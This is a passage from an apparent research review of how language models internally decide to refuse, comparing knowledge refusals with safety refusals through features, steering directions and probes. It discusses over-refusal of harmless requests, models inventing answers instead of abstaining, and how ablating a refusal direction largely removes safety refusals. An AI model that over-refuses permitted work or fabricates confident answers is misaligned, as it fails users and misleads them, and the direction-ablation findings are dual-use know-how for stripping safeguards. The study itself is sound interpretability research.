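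The same concern applies to more extreme amplification. Amplifying answer-promoting components to 10 or more times their normal strength nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions in most models, but models still answered many unanswerable questions even when abstention-promoting components were amplified 1,000 times. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the push towards answering is intrinsically stronger. They point out that a model rescales its residual stream before each layer, so a hugely amplified component makes up almost all of the next layer's input. The model then loses most of its information about the question, and the definition of the margin makes "answering" the likely result.

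### A signal for invented names that favours invention

Nguyen and colleagues show that a model can contain signs that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* also tested this, using 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 of 26 onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

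The researchers then looked for a direction they could add to make the model decline to answer. The difference between the average activations on invented and real names also separated the two sets perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and make up more answers, the opposite of what one would expect from the Claude circuit.

Another direction, which worked better, was the output vectors of words that begin cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", minus those of words that begin confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". Adding this direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things. But we would expect a direction built from cautious opening words to produce cautious openings, so this result is weaker evidence of how the model uses its own signal.

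The team also compared both directions with a refusal direction built from words such as "cannot" and "doesn't". The cosine similarity was −0.06 for the direction based on activations and 0.12 for the one based on opening words. Both are close to zero, although unrelated directions in this model would typically differ from zero by only about 0.02. The researchers warn against using such similarities to predict whether steering will work, because they also found a low similarity for a behaviour they could steer easily.

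They suggest that a tendency to copy the name in the question overwhelms the signal. Near the end of the network, the model predicted the token "Nor" for the Norlandia question with a probability of about 99%. The rest of the residual stream vector was typically 12 times as large as its component along the direction for invented names, and removing that component barely changed the prediction. But the imbalance was even greater for real names, so it doesn't explain why the model makes things up about invented ones.

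The layer where researchers intervene may matter more. Ferrando and colleagues raised refusals in the same model to nearly 100% using an unknown-entity feature from its middle layers. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested a feature from layer 22 that was active on 88% of invented names and no real ones, but amplifying it even to 50 times its normal strength did not change refusals. A signal in the middle layers can still affect the later computation that leads to a refusal, while a signal at layer 22 may come too late. The studies also used different strengths and questions, so the layer is only one possible reason for the different results.

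The signal for invented names didn't produce refusals by itself, but it helped to target them. The researchers rotated the direction based on opening words by 15° towards the refusal direction, then added the result. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for invented facts that sounded plausible. The model unnecessarily refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

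### Why training rewards guessing

Developers want models to decline when they don't know the answer, but models don't use the information they have that would let them do so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that both pretraining and later evaluation reward guessing.

Pretraining would cause errors even if its text contained no falsehoods. A model can learn rules of grammar because they recur often, but a one-off detail such as an obscure person's birthday gives it no pattern to learn from. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has never seen using the Good–Turing estimator, which takes the share of training examples that appear exactly once as an estimate of the probability that a new example is absent from the training data. If 20% of the examples appear once, roughly 20% of new ones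 drawn from the same source will be unfamiliar.

The same reasoning suggests why familiarity with a name doesn't reliably indicate knowledge about the person. A person's name can appear with every fact about them, so the training data may contain the name thousands of times and a particular fact once or never. Training would then produce a strong familiarity signal without teaching the model that fact, as apparently happened with Karpathy.

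Later training could teach the model to decline in such cases, but the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model that knows 60 of 100 answers and declines the rest scores 60. If it guesses on the other 40 and gets four right, it scores 64 but also gives 36 wrong answers. Guessing never lowers the expected score, so developers who choose models by accuracy will favour the one that guesses.

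A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Answering has a higher expected score than declining, which earns zero points, only when the model's probability of being right, *p*, is above *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state how errors are scored so that the model can adjust how often it declines.

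Training on human preferences can also encourage models to answer when they do not know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate replies often prefer fluent, confident ones. A reward model trained on their ratings may score a plausible made-up answer above an honest refusal.

These incentives make it likely that a model's tendency to answer comes first in training and that any tendency to decline develops later. The strength of the tendency to decline depends on how much the developer rewards it. The incentives do not determine which circuit a model will have, and they do not make hallucination inevitable. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

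### Which response is the default?

The word "default" can refer to what a model learned first, what its early layers favour, or what it does unless specific evidence changes its behaviour. The findings in Claude and the open models conflict much less when these meanings are separated. Claude's pretraining taught it to guess, and its finetuning apparently added a refusal that chat context activates. Its layers could still build up an answer before the refusal takes effect. A default-and-inhibit circuit involves only the third kind of default, which the open-model studies did not test.

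The questions also differed. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their study doesn't cover the Karpathy question, which is answerable because he has written papers. Two of their benchmarks supply passages and ask the model to judge whether the text contains the answer, and familiarity with a name helps little with that. KUQ is closer to the Claude prompts because the model must rely on its own knowledge, but its questions have no settled answer, whereas someone could in principle know which papers Josh Batson has written.

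The methods also measure different units. A single MLP sublayer can contain both "can't answer" features and features that promote an answer. If they contribute −3 and +3 to the margin, the sublayer's total is zero, which hides the competition between them. Suppression between features is even harder to detect. When a known-answer feature suppresses a "can't answer" feature in a later layer, a component analysis shows a smaller push towards declining in the later layer but doesn't attribute the change to the known-answer feature.

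Training probably accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found that Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented thing, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused about 40%, and Gemma 2 2B mostly made up answers. The similarity between the refusal direction and the direction based on opening words was low in all three models, so it can't explain the difference. When the researchers pushed Llama away from caution, it made up answers to 80% of these questions and still answered those about real things. The test used only 15 questions of each kind, but Llama's behaviour resembles Claude's much more than Gemma's does.

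A comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after finetuning shows how training can have this effect. The direction based on opening words hardly changed in relation to the refusal direction, but names moved along it. In the base model, real names were closer to the cautious end than invented ones, and the chat model reversed this order. Finetuning had moved the model's activations the right way, but not far enough to stop most of the made-up answers.

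The Claude account and the account from Nguyen and colleagues also describe different failures, which researchers could tell apart by examining a model's internal activity while it hallucinates. The features that promote declining should be weak or inactive if familiarity has wrongly suppressed the refusal, and active but too weak to prevent an answer if the refusal has been outweighed. The Karpathy prompt looks like a case of suppression, because the "can't answer" features became more active once the researchers inhibited their suppressors. The Scottish election question looks like a case of an outweighed refusal, because important components promoted declining even as the model answered. A single model could fail in both ways, and applying both methods to the same open model and the same questions would show how often each failure occurs.

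## Refusing harmful requests: a default or a detector

When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests, they found something closer to a detector, in which refusal stays off until evidence of harm switches it on. An alternative hypothesis is that Claude declines harmful requests in the same way that it declines questions about unknown people. Every request in a chat would activate a safety refusal, and features for benign requests would suppress it. In the toy model, *K* would be replaced by *B*, the evidence that a request is benign, and the model would refuse whenever *B* was too weak. Lindsey and colleagues come close to this hypothesis when they write that "the model is skeptical of user requests by default", but that remark comes from their analysis of the "can't answer" features, which rests on questions about people Claude did not know.

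### From a specific danger to a refusal

Claude refuses to advertise cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which together produce toxic chloramine gas, but it will advertise either substance on its own, so neither word alone causes the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I". In their graph, features for the specific danger activate more general features for harmful requests, which activate features for refusal.

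Claude's replies alone would fit either design. A default refusal could produce them if a request for an ordinary advertisement activated a benign-request feature and the dangerous combination switched it off. The graph favours a detector because the path to refusal starts from the danger and has only positive edges.

General chat features also contribute to some safety refusals. When a user asks Claude directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features and features for human–assistant dialogue both help activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I". The contribution from the dialogue features could be a default drive or part of a detector that works only in conversations.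 The graph doesn't show whether chat context would activate the refusal without the mention of a weapon.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across many prompts. They often found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, upstream of a general harmful-request feature. These upstream features are not specific to chats. They also found refusal features downstream, in later layers. They then built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and were strongly connected to one another. Their output vectors formed loose clusters by meaning, which suggests refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

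However, all 200 prompts were harmful. Features for benign requests would probably be inactive on them, and attribution graphs leave out inactive features. The survey is therefore good evidence that harm features promote refusal, but it provides almost no evidence about whether benign-request features suppress it.

Open models have a similar chain from harm features to refusal features. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected influential features separately for each of seven categories of harm. They classified the features that appeared in all seven categories as refusal features and the others as harm features. Strongly inhibiting the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Inhibiting a random set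 100 times as large reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

About half of the refusal activity remained even after the researchers pushed the harm features below zero. This remainder might come from harm features outside their small selection, or from a default drive that doesn't depend on harm. Their method could not have found a feature that suppresses refusal, because they considered only the features whose vectors aligned most closely with the refusal direction, and a suppressor's vector would tend to point the opposite way.

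Attention heads seem to carry part of the signal. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied refusals of harmful requests and of politically censored topics in Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 2B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In each model he identified a candidate "gate", a middle-layer head that responds to detected content and triggers later "amplifier" heads. Qwen's gate attends mainly to the sensitive word on politically sensitive prompts, but to punctuation on matched harmless prompts. Disabling the gates weakened the contributions of 10 of the 14 later heads tested across the three models.

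This order of events resembles that of a detector, but each gate has only a small effect. Copying a gate's activity from a sensitive prompt into a harmless one shifted the model's predictions by 0.3% to 3.3% of the normal difference between the two prompts. With the gate disabled in Phi, 32 of 33 scored replies were still refusals. Frank also measured how much each component's contribution differed between sensitive and harmless prompts, so a default drive of equal strength on both would not show up.

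### How training might build a detector

Lindsey and colleagues propose that finetuning links together harm concepts from pretraining. The features in Claude fit this proposal, since features for particular harms are mostly active in text like that used for pretraining, while the general harmful-request features are typically active in chats. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data have few refusal features, but this is weaker support because it may be due more to the dictionaries than to the model. A dictionary learns features for what its training text contains, and refusals by an assistant are presumably rare in pretraining text.

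Other evidence shows that some of the wiring exists before finetuning. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* argues that the ability to refuse develops during pretraining, and reports that refusal directions from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B also work in the corresponding base models. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of the harmful queries in one test set. Finetuning therefore seems to strengthen and extend a tendency that base models already have. The refusal rates don't show how selective this tendency is, because they cover only harmful queries.

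One of Yu and colleagues' results looks like evidence for a default. They searched each base model for a small group of MLP neurons that could produce refusals without the others. When only this group, less than 1% of the MLP neurons, was active, every model refused all the harmful queries. The intact models had refused fewer than half, so the other MLP neurons might normally suppress refusal.

But the search rewarded refusals of harmful queries and gave no reward for answering harmless ones, so a fragment of the network that refused everything would have scored just as well. The result shows that a few neurons can be enough to produce refusals, but not that refusal is active in the intact model until something suppresses it. Separate searches of the same model also found different groups of neurons, with an average overlap of only 26%.

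Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested what safety training adds by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Copying the MLP weights transferred much more refusal than copying the attention weights. In one pair of models, the hybrid with copied MLP weights refused 19, 17 and 27 prompts from three sets of 30 harmful prompts, while the hybrid with copied attention weights refused 5, 2 and 10. The MLP hybrid also wrongly refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while the attention hybrid refused none. In this pair, the weights that produce correct refusals also produce false ones. The other pair showed no false refusals, but the researchers tested it on only five harmless prompts.

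### From one refusal direction to several

Researchers studied refusal as a direction before they could trace it through features. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in each chat model they examined strongly influenced refusal. Adding it to the residual stream made models refuse harmless instructions. One model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

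A later study, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), found that a single direction can account for most of a refusal under some conditions. In one model, disabling a circuit that supports the refusal direction reduced the tendency to refuse, and restoring only the direction's strength at layer 15 recovered 94% of that loss. The paper does not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional. Its circuit also describes how the model rebuilds the direction after an intervention has removed it, which may differ from how a prompt normally activates it.

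Larger models seem to use more than one direction for refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that one direction accounts for refusal in small Qwen3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate refusal features that many categories share from those specific to one. Zong and colleagues summarise another group's argument that the directions which produce refusal fill a cone in activation space. The loose clusters in Claude are consistent with this.

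Researchers can't tell from the number of directions whether refusal is a default. Either a default circuit or a detector could act through a single direction, and several directions might belong to several detectors or several defaults. To find out which design a model uses, researchers need to know what makes these directions strong.

### Harmfulness apart from refusal

If refusal depends on a detector, a model should represent harm separately from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. For an activation *x* at either position, they calculated

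score = cosine(*x*, average for refused harmful requests) − cosine(*x*, average for accepted harmless requests)

A positive score means that *x* is closer to the refused harmful requests. To learn what the score measures, the researchers looked at the model's mistakes. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to other harmless requests at the end of the request, but closer to other refused requests at the end of the formatting tokens. The score therefore mainly reflects harmfulness at the earlier position and refusal at the later one.

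Zhao and colleagues computed a direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

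To separate the directions further, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction pushes it towards a negative reply. This may explain the yoga example, where a model could refuse without first judging yoga harmful.

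A detector needs a separate representation of harm, but the steering results don't show how that representation affects refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction, like adding the familiarity direction, strengthens one signal and weakens its opposite. The steered model could therefore refuse because the harm signal activates refusal, or because the harmlessness signal no longer suppresses it.

### False alarms and failed suppression

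Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a question about how to "blow up" a balloon shares a phrase with one about blowing up a house. If the refusal comes from a detector, the wording activated it by mistake. If it comes from a default-and-inhibit circuit, the evidence that the request is benign may have been too weak to switch the refusal off.

Zhao and colleagues rule out, in many cases, the simplest kind of false alarm, in which the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. Their harmfulness score correctly classified 100% of the wrongly refused requests as harmless in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. The models evidently had information that those requests were harmless but refused anyway. The researchers suggest that superficial features of the wording can trigger refusal directly, which would be a false alarm that bypasses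 the judgement of harm. But the results would look the same if the models refused by default and recognising that a request was harmless did too little to suppress the refusal.

Training experiments further support the idea that wording triggers false refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal used in safety training into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They finetuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals, then tested the models on harmless questions that contain risky-sounding language.

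| Form of the refusals in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless questions answered | Mistral 7B: harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and explanation | 39% | 49% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 56% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% |

The table gives results for XSTest, one of the two sets of harmless questions. Removing the stock statement made Llama only slightly less safe. The share of harmful requests it complied with stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Explanations that named the harmful action helped Llama answer more of the harmless questions (80%) than generic ones did (66%).

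Kim and Kim conclude that repeating the same statement teaches a model to associate refusal with surface cues, which could plausibly explain how a detector becomes too sensitive. Stock statements might also strengthen a default that plainly harmless requests can still suppress but ambiguous ones cannot. Under either account, we would expect Llama to solve about the same share of maths word problems after all three kinds of training, as it did, because a maths problem contains no risky wording and is easy to recognise as harmless.

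To distinguish the two failures, researchers would need to examine the model's internal activity while it wrongly refuses a request. They could compare this with its activity on a similar request that it answers, such as how to inflate a balloon.

| Measurement or intervention | False alarm | Failed suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Features for risky words or harm | Active, with positive edges towards refusal | Not needed to support the refusal |
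| Benign-request features | May be as active as on the answered request | Too weak, or have too little effect on refusal |
| Set risky-word features to zero | Refusal ends | Refusal continues |
| Raise benign-request features within their natural range | Refusal continues | Refusal may end |

Some cases would remain unclear. A risky word might suppress the benign-request features, so setting the word's features to zero would end the refusal even in a default circuit. In a detector circuit, benign-request features might also counteract a false alarm. The clearest test would be to set both groups of features to zero and check whether the refusal features stay active. If they do, the refusal does not require the risky wording or any other evidence carried by those groups.

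### When the model does not recognise harm

When a model recognises neither harm nor a benign purpose in a request, refusal should stay active if it is on by default and inactive if it depends on a detector. Lindsey and colleagues' study of a request whose harmful subject Claude did not recognise at first is a partial test. Just before the reply began, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were at only about 2% of their activity on an openly harmful version of the request. When the subject appeared in the reply, two other candidate features were at about 30% and 10%.

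This is poor support for a strong default, because the chat context was present but most of the refusal-related activity was missing. One less specific feature, which is often active in refusals, reached 30% of its usual level just before the reply. This might reflect a weak default tendency to refuse, although it was evidently not enough to produce a refusal.

The researchers then activated a feature for making a bomb at the point where Claude had named the subject but had not connected it with a request for instructions. This activated harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Features for bombs in general raised the probability of a refusal to 6% at most. The refusal therefore seems to depend on detecting a specific harmful request. However, the researchers set the bomb-making feature to ten times the activity it naturally reached later, so the result may exaggerate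 its normal effect.

Frank found that when the signal for detected content was weak in his three models, the gate heads had much less influence and the models mostly did not refuse. Anyone who holds that refusal is the default would have to explain why losing the signal for harm also removes the refusal.

One possible explanation is that harmful requests resembling ordinary tasks might activate benign-request features, which suppress the default. Neither study measured such features. In Qwen, the detection score for the unrecognised requests was lower than the average for harmless ones, so they were not neutral on that scale. The results are evidence against a default refusal that stays active whenever the model fails to recognise harm, but they don't rule out one that benign-looking requests suppress.

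A better neutral input would have no identifiable purpose. Researchers could put random words or incomplete requests into chat format and keep only the prompts on which both harm features and benign-request features are inactive. They would need to measure the safety-refusal features as well as the reply, because a model might ask what the user means, or say that it can't answer, without activating those features.

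### The missing suppressor

A limited search of research papers up to October 2026 found no direct evidence that features for benign requests suppress safety refusal. Direct evidence would be a feature that is active on harmless requests, inhibits refusal features, and causes the model to refuse those requests when researchers remove it. Lindsey and colleagues report no such feature in Claude.

Two findings are compatible with some kind of suppression. Yeo and colleagues found that prompts which get past a model's refusal often reduce the activity of its refusal features. Context can therefore weaken refusal, but it might do so by making harm harder for the model to recognise. In the weight-copying experiments, adding more MLP layers from a safety-trained model sometimes reduced refusals of harmful prompts. Some of those layers might restrain refusal, or the combined weights might work badly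 together because nobody had trained them as one model. In any case, a benign-request suppressor should mainly affect harmless prompts.

The lack of direct evidence counts less against the hypothesis than it would if researchers had searched thoroughly, since most studies began with harmful prompts or with features that promote refusal. Researchers could adapt existing methods to look for features that suppress refusal. Joad and colleagues apply the separation score from Ferrando and colleagues to harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless requests that it answers. Features active mainly on the harmless requests would be candidate suppressors. However, Joad and colleagues measure activity near the start of the reply, where a feature may represent a decision to comply that the model has already made, so a search for suppressors should also include the request's tokens.

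A study modeled on the Michael Jordan experiment, in which some of the suppressed features remained weakly active, could test the candidates. It would look for harmless requests on which a safety-refusal feature remains weakly active, then trace the negative edges into that feature. Setting the sources of those edges to zero would show whether refusal returns without any added evidence of harm.

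## What knowledge refusals and safety refusals share inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline questions about people by default, unless familiarity with the person suppresses the refusal. Its refusals of harmful requests look more like a response to detected harm. Both replies can begin with the same words, so the two circuits may feed into a shared refusal mechanism. Researchers have tested this in open models by computing one refusal direction for missing knowledge and another for harm, then measuring the cosine similarity between them. Published values range from about 0 to about 0.8, and much of that variation seems to come from the choice of prompts.

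### Four versions of one request

The highest figures come from Son and colleagues, who wanted to compare two kinds of refusal without differences in topic affecting the result. They wrote prompts in groups of four, with the same topic and nearly the same wording within each group. The prompts in one group all ask how to find a phone number, and only the owner of the number changes.

| | Model should decline | Model should answer |
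|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | The building's management office |

A language model drafted 600 pairs of prompts that models should refuse, across 20 topics. After several rounds of checks, 269 pairs remained that also had two acceptable controls. Son and colleagues ran these groups of four prompts on six models and kept the 213 groups in which every model refused both prompts in the pair and answered both controls.

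Three of the six models were the released chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The other three were copies that the researchers finetuned further, first to decline questions beyond the model's knowledge and then to refuse harmful requests. Trained in that order, Llama refused 15% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 75% when safety training came first.

The researchers computed a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction for every layer by applying the within-pair subtraction described earlier to the activations at the last token of each prompt. They also trained probes to separate refused prompts from controls for one kind of refusal, then tested them on the other kind. The table shows results at the layer where the two directions were most similar, a quarter to half of the way through each network.

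| Model | Cosine similarity of the two directions | Accuracy of safety probe on knowledge prompts | Accuracy of knowledge probe on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.745 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.711 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.699 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

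A cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 corresponds to an angle of roughly 37° to 46°, whereas unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular. The extra refusal training slightly lowered the similarity in all three families, so that training did not cause the similarity. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, had similarities of 0.78 and 0.72. On a separate set of 125 examples adapted from XSTest, the similarity in Qwen3.5-9B was 0.76.

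### The projection repeats the cosine

Son and colleagues also define a common direction halfway between the two, and report that each refusal direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto it. This sounds like further evidence that most of each refusal is shared, but it follows from the cosine similarity alone. Let *k* and *s* be the knowledge and safety directions, both of length 1. The common direction is

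*c* = (*k* + *s*) / |*k* + *s*|

The squared length of *k* + *s* is 1 + 1 + 2(*k* · *s*), or 2 + 2cos, where cos is the cosine similarity. The projection of *k* onto *c* is therefore

*k* · *c* = (1 + cos) / √(2 + 2cos) = √((1 + cos)/2)

The lowest cosine similarity in the table, 0.699, gives each direction a projection of 0.92 onto the line midway between them, and the highest, 0.794, gives 0.95. The remainder of each direction has length √((1 − cos)/2), which is 0.39 and 0.32 for the same two similarities. Both ranges match the paper's exactly. Two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71 onto the line midway between them, so 0.92 should be compared with 0.71 rather than zero.

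The same algebra affects the "type-specific" remainders. Since *k* and *s* have equal projections onto *c* and their sum lies along *c*, subtracting those projections leaves two vectors that are exact opposites. They define a single axis, with knowledge at one end and safety at the other, so they can't show that knowledge refusal and safety refusal each have a separate component.

Probes provide a check that doesn't depend on cosine similarity. A probe trained to distinguish all refused prompts from all controls beat one trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUROC. A probe trained to distinguish knowledge refusals from safety refusals beat its shuffled-label version by only about 0.11.

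### Why the probes transfer better in one direction

A probe trained on safety prompts classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, about as well as it did on safety prompts. A probe trained on knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while knowledge refusal depends more on a later judgement about whether the question has an answer.

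This asymmetry could come from a difference in thresholds, even if both kinds of refusal lie on the same line. It can't come from the directions themselves, because their projections onto the common direction are equal by construction. To see how thresholds could produce it, suppose each prompt has a single refusal score, which is 0 for knowledge controls, 3 for safety controls and 5 for every prompt the model refuses. A probe trained on knowledge prompts puts its threshold at 2.5, so it labels every safety prompt a refusal and is right 50% of the time. A probe trained on safety prompts puts its threshold at 4 and classifies 100% of knowledge prompts correctly.

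Such scores are plausible, since the safety controls are harmless requests on sensitive subjects and may already score slightly towards refusal. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so reporting it for the transfer tests would help show how much of the gap is due to this. The asymmetry is at least stable across both newer models, the XSTest examples and either order of finetuning.

### Commit, then specify

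Son and colleagues interpret their results as a two-step process they call "commit-then-specify". In their view, a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify whether the reason is a lack of knowledge or a rule.

Some of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to give every token a score. In the final layer of the tuned Llama, the common direction raised the scores of tokens such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two refusal directions linked "Based" and "presently" to knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" to safety refusals. This is good evidence that the common direction includes the wording of a refusal.

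The evidence about when the two kinds of refusal separate is weaker. The researchers took the leftover axis from the final layer and measured how far each kind had moved along it at every earlier layer. Both stayed near zero for most of the network, then separated sharply at the end, with knowledge refusals positive and safety refusals negative. They had to end up on opposite sides because the axis was defined by their difference in the final layer. Repeating the analysis with axes from other layers was a fairer test, and it still put most of the separation late. But activation vectors usually grow longer with depth, and the researchers did not correct for length, so the separation would show some late growth anyway.

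An early commitment also doesn't fit well with the location of the attention heads that contributed most to the common direction. These heads were in the last fifth of the network in the tuned Llama and Qwen, but were spread over the early and middle layers in the tuned Gemma.

In the steering tests, adding either direction to control prompts generally made the tuned models refuse more often. The increase was large for Llama, moderate for Qwen and small for Gemma. Pushing along the leftover axis changed the reasons a model gave, towards missing knowledge one way and safety the other, though the published demonstration covers only one pair of prompts. The refusal-rate tests only added directions to prompts that a model would otherwise answer, so they show that either direction can cause refusals, but not that ordinary refusals depend on the part the two directions share.

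### What the filter leaves in

Keeping only the 213 groups on which all six models behaved as intended gives a clean contrast, but the reason to refuse and the refusal always occur together in these groups, so a direction can't separate recognising a problem from deciding to decline. Zhao and colleagues could separate harmfulness from refusal because they studied requests on which the model made mistakes, which the filter removed here.

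The items that passed the filter are also unusually clear-cut. Before the extra finetuning, Qwen refused every safety prompt among them, but only 12% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set.

A more serious difficulty is that the filter checked whether a model refused, but not why. Most of the 20 topics are sensitive, such as surveillance, malware, weapons and self-harm, and the knowledge prompts cover them too. A request for the phone number of someone called Zane Carter might prompt a refusal on privacy grounds, regardless of how the model treats the novel. If that happened often, the knowledge direction would be partly a safety direction, and a high similarity would be unsurprising. The researchers reviewed 75 groups by hand, but they checked the wording of the prompts, not why the models refused.

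The controls may also add to the similarity. In the example, both controls replace a person with an office, because the instructions for writing controls recommended public institutions for both knowledge and safety prompts. Both subtractions could therefore contain the same "person minus institution" component, which is unrelated to refusing.

Son and colleagues tested whether shared templates explain their result. Activations on the two refused prompts were less similar to each other than activations on the two controls, at every layer of every model. This rules out matching sentence structure alone as the reason refused prompts have similar activations. A common change of content between controls and refused prompts could still explain the result, since controls that all shift towards public institutions would also resemble one another.

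### Studies that find little overlap

Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between the safety and knowledge directions averaged 0.049 across layers and peaked at 0.183. Ablating the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while the rate of knowledge refusals went from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. Ablating the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, so the experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether safety refusals could survive without it.

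Aaliyan also measured a similarity of 0.123 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the same model for which Son and colleagues report 0.711. The studies chose their layers differently, which accounts for some of the gap, but the prompts are the most likely cause.

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) shows how far prompts alone can raise a similarity. Du and Hu studied tasks with no valid answer, such as computing the cotangent of −540°, in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The direction separating these tasks from solvable ones had a similarity of 0.06 to 0.78 with the safety-refusal direction, depending on the model and the type of task. When they removed the 100 main ways in which solvable prompts differ from one another, which mostly reflect topic and format, the similarity fell to between 0.02 and 0.13. Values as high as those in Son and colleagues' table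 can therefore arise largely from shared content.

Impossible tasks may also be a poor test of a shared refusal mechanism, because models seldom refuse them in the usual way. For each combination of model and task type that Du and Hu checked, none of the 50 replies was a plain refusal. The models either gave an answer or pointed out the problem without refusing outright. The direction associated with pointing out the problem had a similarity of only 0.08 with the direction for safety refusal.

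### Steering one kind of refusal and measuring another

Two directions can have low similarity and still not be independent in their effects. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* makes this point about perpendicular refusal directions, and Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) provide an example in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. In experiments on Qwen3-4B, they computed three directions, each from 64 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair shared a template and differed in one or two phrases.

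| Reason to decline | Prompt the model should decline | Matching prompt it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The release date of the film *Casino Royale* | The release date of the 2006 film |
| Missing knowledge | The author of *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel | The author of *Pride and Prejudice* |
| Harm | A tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

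The team added or subtracted each direction at every layer and measured how often the model declined, using 128 new pairs for each kind of refusal. In the middle layers, each direction controlled its own kind of refusal, and random vectors of the same length had no clear effect. Directions from matched pairs worked better than directions from unrelated datasets.

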